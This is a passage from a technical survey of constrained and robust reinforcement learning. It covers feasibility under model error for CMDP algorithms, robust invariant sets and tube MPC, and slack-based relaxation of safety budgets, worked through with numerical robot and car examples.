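$$\min_{\pi}\max\Big\{\,y - \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_P(\pi),\;\; \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} C_P(\pi) - d\,\Big\} \le 0$$

The inner training loop reduces whichever is larger, the shortfall from a target reward or the excess cost. An outer loop raises the target after a success and lowers it after a failure, halving the range of possible targets each time. The first version of the paper presented this method as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for a robust CMDP.

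That guarantee was wrong, as an erratum to the paper now states. The reformulation is sound, but the inner loop can also get stuck. The 2026 counterexample has two worlds, and only costs matter. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but every small change to the first makes it worse in at least one world. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also constructs a robust problem where a policy can get stuck this way.

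With a budget of 0.3, a designer who starts training near the worse policy could conclude that no policy is feasible, even though one with a cost of 0.1 exists. When the list of worlds lacks rectangular structure, a failed attempt to minimise cost is therefore weak evidence that no feasible policy exists.

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) switches between reducing cost and raising reward. If the worst-case cost exceeds the budget by more than a tolerance, it updates the policy to reduce that cost. If the cost is acceptable but the worst-case reward is well below the best so far, it updates the policy to raise that reward. Otherwise, it saves the policy and makes its reward the new target.

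After T updates, the excess cost and the shortfall in reward are at most of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the diameter of the uncertainty set. This diameter is the largest total variation distance between two of the set's worlds at any state and action. More training shrinks the first term toward zero but doesn't reduce the second. Ma and colleagues left out the second term in an earlier version and added it after a reviewer discussion exposed the mistake.

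This weakens the safety guarantee, because the policy may exceed its budget by an amount that grows with the uncertainty it was supposed to handle. Tightening the budget can compensate, but a larger uncertainty set then requires a larger feasibility margin and usually reduces the margin available.

Robust constrained policy optimisation, a method from 2024, was an earlier attempt to handle large and continuous state spaces. Its guarantees covered the worst-case reward and constraint violation at each update. The more recent methods aim to guarantee the quality of the final policy, and each needs a different assumption about feasibility:

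| Method | Required policy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian method, one world | One strictly under budget, to limit the multiplier | The Lagrangian problem has the correct best value |
| Epigraph search | One within budget in every world | None in general, since the erratum |
| RRPO | One within budget in every world | Excess cost and lost reward shrink to an amount proportional to c |
| RCVI | One within budget on every possible run | Expected cost at most ε over budget, and reward at most ε below the best such policy |

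Besides these assumptions, RRPO needs accurate estimates of worst-case reward and cost, and every policy must have some chance of visiting every state. RCVI needs enough samples from the simulator.

RCVI's feasibility assumption is the strictest, because a single possible run over budget disqualifies a policy, however unlikely that run is. If the uncertainty set is a total-variation ball, it includes transitions to any state with some small probability, so the assumption fails whenever one of those states makes it impossible to stay within budget. Ganguly and Ghosh note that Kullback–Leibler sets make the assumption easier to satisfy, because they allow only transitions that already occur in the simulator.

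### Worst-case, average and risk-based constraints

A designer who can assign probabilities to the worlds can use a less strict constraint than the worst case. An average constraint limits the expected cost over all the worlds, as domain randomisation does. A risk-based constraint can limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share of worlds, such as the worst 60% by probability. For every policy, the average cost is at most the CVaR, which is at most the worst-case cost. With the same limit, a policy that meets the worst-case constraint therefore meets the CVaR constraint, and any policy that meets the CVaR constraint meets the average one.

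Suppose the designer of the steering example thinks there is an 80% chance that left is correct. The average cost is then 8 − 6q, so a policy meets the budget of 4 if it steers left at least two thirds of the time. For q above 0.5, the worst 60% consists of the whole 20% chance that right is correct and 40 points of the chance that left is. The average cost over that share is (4 − 2q)/0.6. These are the stationary policies that each constraint accepts:

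| Constraint | Policies accepted |
|---|---|
| Average over worlds | Left at least 67% of the time |
| CVaR, worst 60% | Left at least 80% of the time |
| CVaR, worst 50% | Left every time |
| Worst case | None |

The three less strict constraints have feasible policies because they allow a high cost in the less likely world. Always steering left satisfies all three, but it has a 20% chance of being wrong at every step, for a cost of 10. The policy that learns from its first mistake satisfies all four constraints with a cost of 0.5.

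Adding a world to the list can only exclude policies under the worst-case constraint, but under an average constraint an easy new world can also admit some. Widening the range of a randomised simulator can do the same.

The worst-case constraint needs no probabilities, but it depends only on the worst world. Abate and colleagues give an example in which all policies have the same worst-case reward, but one is better in every other world. They propose choosing, among the policies with the best worst-case reward, one for which no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. A designer could apply the same rule to the feasible policies of a robust CMDP without loosening the safety constraint.

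## Constraints that must hold at every moment

In the steering example, the car that learned from its first mistake met its budget in both worlds, even though a wheel crossed the edge of the track in half of its runs. If there is a cliff beyond the edge, that is far too often. The designer then needs a state-wise constraint, which applies to the state at every step instead of to a total:

$$x_t \in \mathcal{X} \quad \text{for every } t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

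Here 𝒳 is the set of permitted states. A single violation breaks the constraint, even if the policy stays in 𝒳 for the rest of the run.

Whether any policy can satisfy a constraint at every moment depends on the system's starting state. A car already skidding towards a cliff may have no safe policy, while a parked car has at least one. Control engineers therefore look for the feasible region, the set of states from which some policy satisfies the constraint forever.

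### How a controller runs out of safe plans

Suppose the state is a single number x, such as the tilt of a balancing robot, and the simulator moves it as follows:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t, \qquad |u_t| \le 1, \qquad |x_t| \le 10$$

When the control u is zero, the tilt x grows by 20% per step. At x = 5 it grows by 1, which full control can just cancel. Beyond 5, the tilt keeps growing even under full control. From 5.8, for example, it rises to 5.96, then 6.15, and passes 10 on the eleventh step. The feasible region is therefore −5 to 5, half of the permitted range.

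A controller that looks only a few steps ahead can leave this region without detecting it. Suppose it earns more reward for a larger tilt and accepts any action that begins a five-step plan staying within 10. At x = 4 it pushes outwards to 5.8, because such a plan is easy to find. It then moves to 7.41, the farthest state its check allows. The robot is still within the permitted range, but every five-step plan from 7.41 breaks the limit, so no policy can keep it within that range.

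Yang and colleagues call a state initially feasible if some policy satisfies the designer's planning constraint from there, and endlessly feasible if this stays true at every later step, whichever permitted actions the controller takes. Under the five-step check, every state up to about 7.01 is initially feasible, but none is endlessly feasible, because a controller that keeps pushing outwards eventually reaches a state from which no policy satisfies the constraint, wherever it starts. If the check instead requires both the current and the next state to be between −5 and 5, every state in that range is endlessly feasible.

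Yang and colleagues prove that the largest endlessly feasible region any planning constraint can produce is the set of states from which some policy satisfies the real constraint forever. They also prove that loosening a planning constraint that is already looser than the real one can only enlarge the initially feasible region and shrink the endlessly feasible one. In their emergency-braking task, a controller that planned five steps ahead was braking as hard as it could by the fourth step, but by then it could no longer avoid a violation.

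### The largest safe interval

Simulator error enters this example as a disturbance w, the difference between the real next state and the predicted one:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le W$$

W is now the largest possible error in one step, not the cost function of the earlier sections. The controller observes x_t but not w_t before choosing u_t. The error can come from a wrong parameter or missing physics, as long as it never exceeds W.

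*A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) defines a robust control invariant set as a set of permitted states in which every state has a control that keeps the next state in the set for every possible disturbance w. *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) proves that a controller can keep the state in the permitted set 𝒳 forever from at least one starting point exactly when 𝒳 contains such a set. The largest such set is the feasible region.

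For the tilting robot, an interval from −r to r has to meet two conditions. At its edge, full control has to overcome both the growth and the worst disturbance:

$$1.2\,r - 1 + W \le r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r \le \frac{1-W}{0.2}$$

The interval must also be wide enough for the disturbance, which can put the next state anywhere in a range of width 2W whatever control the robot chooses, so r must be at least W. Together the two conditions are sufficient, because the controller can then always bring the predicted state within r − W of zero.

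| W | Smallest possible r | Largest possible r | Largest safe interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 to 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | −0.83 to 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | None |

The safe interval vanishes abruptly because it can't shrink to a point. As W grows, its largest possible radius falls and its smallest possible radius rises. The two are equal at W = 0.83, and above that value no interval satisfies both conditions.

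This rules out intervals, but a proof has to rule out every policy. Suppose W is greater than 1/1.2. Whatever the first control is, either +W or −W takes the state to a distance of at least W from zero. Say the state is now positive, and let the disturbance stay at +W from then on. Even against full control,

$$x_{t+1} - r^* \ge 1.2\,(x_t - r^*), \qquad r^* = \frac{1-W}{0.2}$$

When W exceeds 1/1.2, it also exceeds r*, so the state is beyond r* after the first step. Its distance from r* then grows by at least 20% per step until the state passes 10. The threshold is 1/1.2 because a push of W grows to 1.2W before the next push arrives, and a control of 1 must be able to cancel it.

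The limit of 10 doesn't appear in the threshold. If W is 0.9, raising the limit to 1,000 only delays the guaranteed violation from step 19 to step 44. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) proves a more general result for linear systems with several state variables. If deviations in some direction grow by a factor a > 1 and the permitted range is large enough, no policy is safe once the disturbance in that direction exceeds 1/a times the effect of the control.

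One of the paper's two-variable examples has growth factors of 1.2 and −1.5. The paper's formula shows that no policy can guarantee safety once each component of the disturbance can reach about 0.29. The direction with slower growth sets this limit because the control has little effect there. The formula is only a sufficient condition for impossibility, so safety may also be impossible at a smaller disturbance.

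When deviations die out by themselves, the permitted range affects whether a safe set exists. For such systems without control, *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) proves that a safe set exists exactly when the permitted range contains the smallest closed set that the disturbance can't push the state out of. If x_{t+1} = 0.8x_t + w_t, with w_t between −W and W, that smallest set is −5W to 5W. If the permitted range is −10 to 10, every permitted state is safe for W up to 2, and none is safe for any larger W.

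In more complicated systems, the designer can look for the feasible region by elimination. The designer starts with all permitted states, removes those from which no control guarantees that the next state is still in the set, and repeats. With W = 0.5, the tilting robot's interval shrinks from 10 to 8.75, then 7.71, and approaches 2.5. If a round removes every state, no safe policy exists. Bertsekas warns that in some systems a state can remain after every round without being safe forever, but this can't happen when the dynamics are continuous and the ranges of states and controls are closed and bounded, as they are here.

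### When an empty region is a false alarm

The disturbance in the proof never changes after the first step. Without knowing the direction of the simulator's error, the robot therefore has no safe policy, even if it knows that the error is constant. Memory was enough for the steering car because it could make one mistake and still satisfy its constraint. The robot learns the direction from its first step, but by then it may be too far out to recover.

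A designer who knows the direction of the error in advance can do much better. If the error is always +0.9, the robot can stay between −9.5 and 0.5 forever. At −9.5, full control in the positive direction gives 1.2 × (−9.5) + 1 + 0.9 = −9.5, and at 0.5, full control in the negative direction gives 1.2 × 0.5 − 1 + 0.9 = 0.5. The real problem then has a safe interval 10 units wide, although the robust analysis with W = 0.9 finds none.

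An empty robust region can therefore be a false alarm, just like an empty penalised set. Setting W too low can also make unsafe starting states look safe.

### Gradual and sudden loss

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, observe that model error degrades cumulative costs gracefully, but not necessarily strict safety. The tilting robot shows the difference. Suppose it starts at zero, each step outside the limit costs 1, and γ = 0.9. With the best policy and the worst disturbance, the results are:

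| W | First violation | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Never | 0 |
| 0.84 | Step 31 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | Step 19 | 1.35 |
| 1 | Step 14 | 2.29 |

Just above the threshold, the violation comes so late that discounting gives it almost no weight. A budget of 1 is therefore still feasible at W = 0.84, but the state-wise constraint is not, because a violation at step 31 counts as much as one at step 1.

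The feasible set under a budget also becomes empty at an exact point, but just past that point the best policy is only slightly over budget. This follows from the earlier cost bounds, since for a fixed γ, halving the simulator's error at least roughly halves the possible change in cost. The robot's state has no such proportional bound. An error slightly above the threshold leaves a remainder that the control can't cancel, which grows by 20% at every step without limit.

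A given starting state can lose its safety guarantee well before the whole safe region disappears. A robot that starts at 2.4 is safe for W up to 0.52. At W = 0.53, the largest safe interval is −2.35 to 2.35, so that robot is no longer guaranteed to stay safe, but one that starts at 2.3 still is.

### Planning with tightened constraints

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan a finite sequence of controls, applies only the first, observes the new state and plans again. If the model is wrong, the system can reach a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. Robust MPC guards against this by planning with constraints stricter than the real ones.

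Raković and Mayne plan with a model that has no disturbance. A feedback law then adds a correction to the planned control, based on the difference between the real state and the planned state. The designer finds a set that this difference never leaves, whatever the disturbance does. Placing this set around each planned state forms a tube that contains the real trajectory. The plan must keep the whole tube within the permitted states and leave enough control for the corrections.

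For the tilting robot with W = 0.5, a correction of −1.2(x − z) cancels the old difference at each step, so only the newest disturbance remains. The difference is then at most 0.5 and the correction at most 0.6. The plan has to satisfy

$$|z_t| \le 10 - 0.5 = 9.5, \qquad |\bar u_t| \le 1 - 0.6 = 0.4$$

A control of 0.4 can keep the planned state within 0.4/0.2 = 2 of zero forever. Adding the tube's radius of 0.5 gives 2.5, so in this example the tightening doesn't exclude any state from the largest safe interval. At W = 1/1.2, the corrections need all of the control, leaving none for the plan.

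A poor choice of feedback can make the tightened problem infeasible at a smaller W than necessary. With a weaker correction of −0.7(x − z), half of the difference between x and z carries over to the next step. The difference can then reach 2W, which requires a correction of 1.4W. This exceeds the available control once W is above 0.71. For W between 0.71 and 0.83, a safe interval exists, but this controller has no permitted plan.

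Raković and Mayne therefore use optimisation to choose feedback that limits how much of the state and control ranges the tube takes up. In their two-variable example, the corrections need at most about 0.88 of a control limit of 2.4. *Receding-Horizon Control of Constrained Uncertain Linear Systems with Disturbances* (Chisci, Falugi and Zappa, 2002) studies how the choice of feedback trades off a larger set of allowed starting states against a smaller region in which the state finally stays.

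The controller plans again at every step, so it needs a feasible plan each time. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) defines recursive feasibility to mean that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will also have one at the next step, after the controller has acted on the uncertain system. The usual way to ensure this is a terminal constraint, which requires the last planned state to be in a set where a known controller can keep it within the tightened constraints forever. For the tilting robot, this set can be −2 to 2.

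The controller then constructs the next plan by dropping the first step of the old plan and adding one step of the known controller at the end. The disturbance can't invalidate this plan, because the real state is still inside the tube around the planned state. Raković and Mayne prove that a feasible plan therefore exists after every allowed disturbance.

A long enough plan can sometimes replace the terminal constraint. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann prove this in *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* for linear systems that a controller can stabilise, with quadratic costs and convex constraints. The required length depends on how close the system may start to the edge of the feasible region. Their controller is designed to bring the system to rest, whereas one rewarded for tilting outwards would eventually have no permitted plan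 left, however far ahead it planned.

For nonlinear systems, which include most robots, designers generally can't compute an invariant set exactly. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2023) notes that the classic guarantees no longer hold when the set is only approximate, and proposes a controller that needs weaker assumptions. Even a small error can let the robot leave the set. Without disturbances, if a designer uses −5.1 to 5.1 instead of −5 to 5, a robot at 5.1 moves to at least 5.12. Choosing a smaller set isn't always safe either, because with W = 0.5, the interval −0.4 to 0.4 is too narrow to contain the disturbance.

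### Carrying a safety certificate to a fuller model

Rabiei and colleagues replace the absolute guarantee with a probability. They train a policy on a simplified model and bound the chance that it stays safe for T steps on the full one. Their example is a drone that moves in a vertical plane. In the simplified model, the drone reaches any commanded pitch angle instantly. In the full model, a separate tracking controller rotates the drone to that angle, so its pitch lags behind the command.

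For this drone, the theorem assumes the following:

- The pitch affects the drone's position and velocity, but they don't affect the pitch.
- If the real pitch equals the commanded one, both models give the same probabilities for the next position and velocity.
- Each step, the average tracking error is at most α times the previous error plus β times the average change in the command, where α is less than 1.
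- These average changes add up to at most D over the whole run.
- Both models start from the same distribution of positions and velocities.
- Changing the pitch by some amount changes the next-state probabilities by at most L times that amount, in total variation distance.

During training, the expected number of unsafe steps in the simplified model has to be at most δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step is then also at most δ. In the full model, each step adds at most L times the current tracking error to the probability that the two runs have diverged. The effect of an initial error or a change in command shrinks by a factor of α per step, so adding it up over all the steps multiplies it by at most 1/(1 − α). If e₀ is the initial tracking error, this gives

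$$\Pr(\text{safe for } T \text{ steps}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{L\,(e_0 + \beta D)}{1-\alpha}$$

With δ = 0.025, L = 0.1, e₀ = 0.01, β = 0.5, D = 0.1 and α = 0.8, the last term is 0.03 and the guaranteed probability of safety is 94.5%. This probability falls gradually, in proportion to the tracking error.

Rabiei and colleagues suggest compensating for the loss with a stricter limit in training, but this budget tightening can also leave no feasible policy. With these numbers, guaranteeing 97.5% safety would require training with δ = −0.005, which no policy can satisfy. A tracking controller with α = 0.5 reduces the last term to 0.012, so training with δ = 0.013 is enough.

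In the experiments, the drone had to keep its horizontal position at or below 9 while flying to a goal exactly on that boundary. Rabiei and colleagues trained one policy on the simplified model and tested it on the full model, using 100 starting conditions for each of many tracking controller settings. They varied the controller's natural frequency, which sets how fast it responds, from 2 to 12 radians per second, and its damping ratio from 0.2 to 1. All the violations occurred at frequencies of 5 or less combined with damping ratios of 0.6 or less, where the tracking error was also highest.

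The pattern supports the claim that better tracking preserves safety, but the experiments don't test the theorem's guarantee directly. Both models are simulations, and Rabiei and colleagues compare failure rates with tracking error, not with the value of the bound. No failures in 100 runs is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

The drone equations contain no noise, so even a tiny difference in pitch can give a total variation distance of 1, as with the earlier car that stops a centimetre late. In that case, no finite L satisfies the last assumption.

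The training constraint was also looser than the theorem requires. Rabiei and colleagues divided the discounted number of unsafe steps by the length of the run before comparing it with δ = 0.025. In a run of 200 steps, that would allow about 5 unsafe steps on average, while the theorem allows 0.025.

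## What training algorithms do when no policy satisfies the constraint

A designer can unknowingly set a constraint that no policy meets by tightening the budget too far or raising λ too high. Most training algorithms don't check whether any policy meets the constraint. They run for the planned number of updates and return a policy anyway.

### A multiplier that never stops rising

Primal-dual training is the earlier method with an adaptive Lagrange multiplier ν, which maximises J(π) − ν(C(π) − d). As and colleagues update ν with the standard rule

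$$\nu_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \nu_k + \eta\,(C(\pi_k) - d)\}$$

where η is the step size. If every policy exceeds the budget by at least δ, ν rises by at least ηδ at every update, so that

$$\nu_k \ge \nu_0 + k\,\eta\,\delta$$

The effect on the policy follows from a comparison with the minimum-cost policy. If π_ν maximises the objective at some ν, it does at least as well there as the minimum-cost policy, which gives

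$$C(\pi_\nu) - C^{\min} \le \frac{R}{\nu}$$

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest total reward that any policy can get. If R is 100, a multiplier of 1,000 keeps the cost within 0.1 of the minimum. Reward then matters only in the choice between policies with almost equal costs.

In the earlier two-action problem, if the budget is 5.4 and the designer assumes a gap of 0.15, no policy satisfies the constraint, because the penalised cost is 6.75 for the bold action and 5.85 for the cautious one. With ν starting at 0 and a step size of 0.1, training first picks the bold action, and ν rises by 0.135 per update. The cautious action has the better objective once ν exceeds 1, which happens after eight updates, when ν reaches 1.08. The policy then stays the same, while ν rises by 0.045 per update for as long as training runs.

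Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show this loss of reward on a simulated robot that monitors three areas. The robot had to spend a minimum time in two areas and as much time as possible in the third. They deliberately set minimums that the robot couldn't meet, and an ordinary primal-dual method returned a policy that never monitored the third area.

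### Cost-reducing updates in CRPO

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) introduced constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), which uses no Lagrange multiplier. Before each update, the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost. If the estimate exceeds the budget by more than a set tolerance, the update reduces cost and ignores reward. Otherwise, the update raises reward, and the algorithm adds the current policy to a list. At the end, it returns a policy chosen at random from that list.

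If every policy exceeds the budget by more than the tolerance and the cost estimates are accurate, CRPO uses every update to reduce cost. It saves only policies whose estimated cost exceeds the budget by no more than the tolerance, so it has nothing to return. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case because it compares the returned policy with the best feasible one, and neither exists. RRPO, which Ma and colleagues adapted from CRPO, also saves only policies that pass its cost check.

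The version of CRPO that As and colleagues describe returns the last policy and keeps no list, so it lacks the clear warning that an empty list would give. It also estimates cost by averaging the predicted remaining cost over states from stored experience rather than over starting states. Suppose a car always starts too close to an obstacle, but most of the stored states come from the safe driving afterwards. The average can then be within budget even though the cost from the start exceeds it, in which case training goes back to raising reward.

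The tolerance can also hide the fact that a constraint is slightly infeasible. Xu and colleagues set it to 0.5 in their experiments. If the budget is 10 and the minimum achievable cost is 10.3, CRPO with that tolerance accepts policies that cost up to 10.5, and training looks normal.

A fixed penalty on reward makes infeasibility harder to detect because it doesn't include a budget. In the two-action problem, a weight of 2 selects the cautious action and a weight of 0.5 selects the bold one, whatever the budget. Capping ν in primal-dual training has the same effect, because in an infeasible problem ν rises to the cap and stays there, acting as a fixed penalty.

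### The race car with a zero budget

As and colleagues tested budget tightening on their race car. They trained policies in simulation with budgets of 7.5 and 0, without the disagreement penalty, and ran them on the real car. Tightening lowered the real cost, but neither budget brought it within the real limit, whereas SPiDR with λ = 45 did.

The paper attributes the failure at zero budget partly to the solver. Its primal-dual method didn't converge to a policy that satisfied the constraint, and the paper cites earlier work in which CRPO and primal-dual methods struggled with zero budgets.

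The zero-budget problem does have a solution if the simulated car starts at rest inside the arena, because a parked car incurs no cost. The update rule may explain why training did not find this solution. Costs are never negative, so with d = 0 the multiplier can never fall, and every cost raises it, including costs from random exploratory actions. CRPO has a similar problem, because a neural network rarely predicts a cost of exactly zero, and any positive estimate triggers another cost-reducing update. Both algorithms therefore behave much as they would if no policy were feasible.

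The zero-budget run is therefore weak evidence against tightening the budget. A policy that really reached zero cost by staying parked would have been safe on the real car too. The run with a budget of 7.5 is a fairer test. If training met that budget in simulation, the margin was too small to cover the gap between this simulator and the real car.

### Telling an empty set from a failed search

Primal-dual training can end on an infeasible policy even when feasible ones exist. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) points out that such methods converge to the right objective value but can't guarantee a feasible result. Guaranteeing feasibility requires choosing at random among all the solutions produced during training.

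The two-action problem shows why. With a budget of 5.85 and the exact penalty, a policy is feasible if it takes the bold action at most half the time. Training pushes the policy toward the bold action whenever ν is below 1 and toward the cautious one whenever ν is above 1. The bold action is 0.45 over budget and the cautious one 0.45 under, so ν moves back and forth around 1. The policies meet the budget on average, but if training stops when the policy takes the bold action, the final policy has a cost of 6.3.

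A multiplier that keeps rising is a better sign of an empty set than a single bad policy, but it isn't proof. A solver that is stuck on a poor policy, always 0.45 over budget, produces the same steady rise as a problem in which 0.45 is the best possible. The cost-only training described earlier gives a more direct test:

1. Minimise the penalised cost alone, from several random starting points.
2. Take the policy with the lowest cost and run it in new simulated episodes. The old ones won't do, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low.
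3. Compute the average cost and its standard error. If 400 episodes have an average of 9.2 and a standard deviation of 6, the standard error is 0.3 and the 95% interval is about 8.6 to 9.8.
4. Compare the interval with the budget. If the interval lies below the budget, a feasible policy almost certainly exists. If it lies above, the search has failed to find one. If it contains the budget, run more episodes.
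5. Repeat at several values of λ, including zero, and record each policy's simulated cost and total disagreement separately.

If the search finds a feasible policy at λ = 0 but not at the chosen λ, the penalty is the likely cause. If it fails even at λ = 0, the first things to check are the budget, the simulators and the solver.

Separate records of C_sim and V also make it possible to detect some failed searches. A policy's penalised cost is C_sim + λV, so the penalised cost of a policy found at one λ can be calculated at every other λ. In the example of two routes, the slow one has a simulated cost of 6 and a disagreement of 0.5. If the search finds it at λ = 2 but returns a policy with a penalised cost of 11 at λ = 4, the second search failed, because the slow route's penalised cost at λ = 4 is only 8.

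Even if every search finds the same lowest cost, that cost is only an upper bound on C^min. The searches may all have stopped at a local minimum, or a better policy may need memory that the trained network lacks. Proving that no policy satisfies the constraint requires a lower bound on C^min that exceeds the constraint's limit. The function W described earlier gives a lower bound if W(s) ≤ c(s,a) + γE[W(s′)] for every state s and action a.

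Cost-only training can supply a candidate for W, which is its prediction of the remaining cost. If this prediction violates the inequality by at most e at any state and action, subtracting e/(1 − γ) from it everywhere restores the inequality. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the correction is 1, so a predicted cost of 11.5 from the start proves that no policy costs less than 10.5 and that a budget of 10 is infeasible. Finding the largest violation over all states and actions is easy on a small grid but rarely possible for a robot with continuous positions and speeds.

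### Relaxing the constraint at a price

Once the designer knows or suspects that the set is empty, one option is to let training exceed the budget and charge for the excess. A slack variable u measures how far the limit moves:

$$\max_{\pi,\; u \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - h(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d + u$$

The function h gives the penalty for relaxing the constraint, in units of reward. A large enough u always makes the problem feasible. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) develop this approach for supervised learning in *Resilient Constrained Learning* and test it on image classification and on training across many separate datasets. Ding and colleagues extend it to reinforcement learning.

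At the best u, a little more slack adds as much penalty as reward, so h′(u) = ν. With the quadratic penalty h(u) = βu²/2, this gives u = ν/β, a formula that *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) also derives for training neural networks. The multiplier can now settle, because it stops rising when ν = β(C(π) − d).

In the two-action problem with a budget of 5.4 and an assumed gap of 0.15, different prices give these results:

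| β | Slack u | Bold action | Relaxed limit d + u | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.35 | Always | 6.75 | 6.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 61% of the time | 6.40 | 5.95 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 6% of the time | 5.90 | 5.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | Never | 5.85 | 5.40 |

Only the last policy meets the original budget in reality, and the designer couldn't have known that from simulation.

Penalizing slack quadratically also relaxes constraints that are feasible. The penalty for a small amount of slack is close to zero, so training uses some whenever the constraint holds back the reward. With the exact penalty and a budget of 5.85, feasible policies exist, but training raises the limit to 5.95 even at β = 10. Hounie and colleagues intend the method to relax a constraint more if it is harder to satisfy. That makes sense for a requirement that someone guessed, but a safety limit may be right even if meeting it sacrifices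 a lot of reward.

A linear penalty on slack, h(u) = wu, does not relax a feasible constraint if w is at least as large as the optimal multiplier in the original problem. Hounie and colleagues show that penalizing slack linearly is equivalent to training with a fixed penalty as long as the solution is at or over its limit. A designer who trains with a fixed penalty on an infeasible problem is therefore already relaxing the constraint, but without choosing or recording the slack.

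Another approach is to relax the constraints by the smallest amount that makes them feasible, then optimise the objective. The augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty for violations to the usual multiplier term, does this for convex problems. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) extends it to constraints of unequal importance. If the more important constraint is feasible by itself, the extended method satisfies it exactly and minimises the violation of the less important one.

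They tested this on a simulated car that learned from demonstrations in which a pedestrian sometimes stepped onto the road. One constraint limited total acceleration, and the other required braking hard enough to stop in time. In some situations the car couldn't do both. These were the collision rates:

| Driver | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both constraints, equal priority | 14% |
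| Both constraints, braking first | 0% |

When the two constraints had equal priority, training compromised on both. The result for the car is encouraging, but the proof does not guarantee it, because the proof covers convex problems and the car's policy was a neural network.

Relaxation leaves a weaker safety claim. If the penalty covers the simulator's error, a policy that meets the relaxed constraint satisfies

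$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le C_{\text{pen}}(\pi) \le d + u$$

The designer can still promise a limit of d + u, but not d. Ding and colleagues' convergence guarantee also covers only the relaxed constraint. After T updates, the average violation of that constraint is at most of order 1/√T, but the original constraint may stay violated however long training runs.

Lowering λ until some policy passes is also a relaxation, although the budget appears unchanged. If λ₀ is large enough to cover the simulator's error and the designer trains with a smaller λ₁, a policy that passes satisfies only

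$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le d + (\lambda_0 - \lambda_1)\,V(\pi)$$

With a budget of 10 and λ₀ = 9, the slow route has a penalised cost of 10.5 and fails the constraint. At λ₁ = 8, its penalised cost is exactly 10, so it passes, but its real cost could still be 10.5.

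## Why conservative policies can still be useful

At λ = 9, the slow route's penalized cost is 10.5, which exceeds its budget of 10. But if the penalty is a valid bound on the simulator's error, the route's real cost could be anywhere from 1.5 to 10.5, and nearly all of that range is within the budget. A designer who rejects the route may be discarding a safe and useful policy.

The case for conservative policies, which give up reward to keep their cost low or to stay where the designer trusts the simulator, has three premises:

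1. Meeting the penalised constraint is sufficient for safety in reality, but not necessary.
2. A policy that fails the constraint may therefore still be safe.
3. The reward that the penalty rules out may be small, or the real machine may be unable to earn it.

If all three hold, the designer loses little by using a cautious policy, and one that narrowly fails the constraint is worth testing carefully. It may also be a good starting point for learning on the real machine, which is how Wendl and colleagues use such policies.

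### Safe policies that fail the constraint

SPiDR's penalty only estimates the simulator's error, so in practice a pass is evidence of safety, not proof. A safe policy can also fail. The earlier fast route across open floor failed by a wide margin, although its real cost was well within the budget.

When a policy's penalised cost exceeds the budget, how much the designer should worry depends on how much of that cost is penalty. Suppose two policies each have a penalised cost of 11 and the budget is 10. The first has a simulated cost of 9 and a penalty of 2, so it is unsafe if the simulator underestimates its cost by more than 1 out of a possible 2. The second has a simulated cost of 2 and a penalty of 9, so it is unsafe only if the underestimate is more than 8 out of a possible 9, which requires nearly the worst error at nearly every step. The bound does not give the probability of either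 error.

Caution can also make up for a known amount of error. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* compares a risk-neutral policy, based on the average cost of actions, with a cautious one, based only on the upper tail of possible costs. The cautious policy can meet the real constraint if it lowers the cost by at least as much as the sim-to-real gap can raise it. To rely on this, the designer must know the most the gap can add. For example, if the neutral policy just meets a budget of 10 in simulation, the cautious one costs 3 less, and the gap can add at most 2.5, the real cost is at most 9.5.

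### Reward that the real machine can't earn

Simulator error affects reward as well as cost. As and colleagues assume that a policy's remaining reward, like its remaining cost, changes by a limited amount when the state changes. If L_J is that limit, the argument behind the cost bound gives

$$\big|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big| \le \gamma L_J\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t e(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

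where J_sim is the average reward over the randomised simulators and e is the largest simulator error at each step. A policy that runs up a large penalty therefore also has an unreliable reward.

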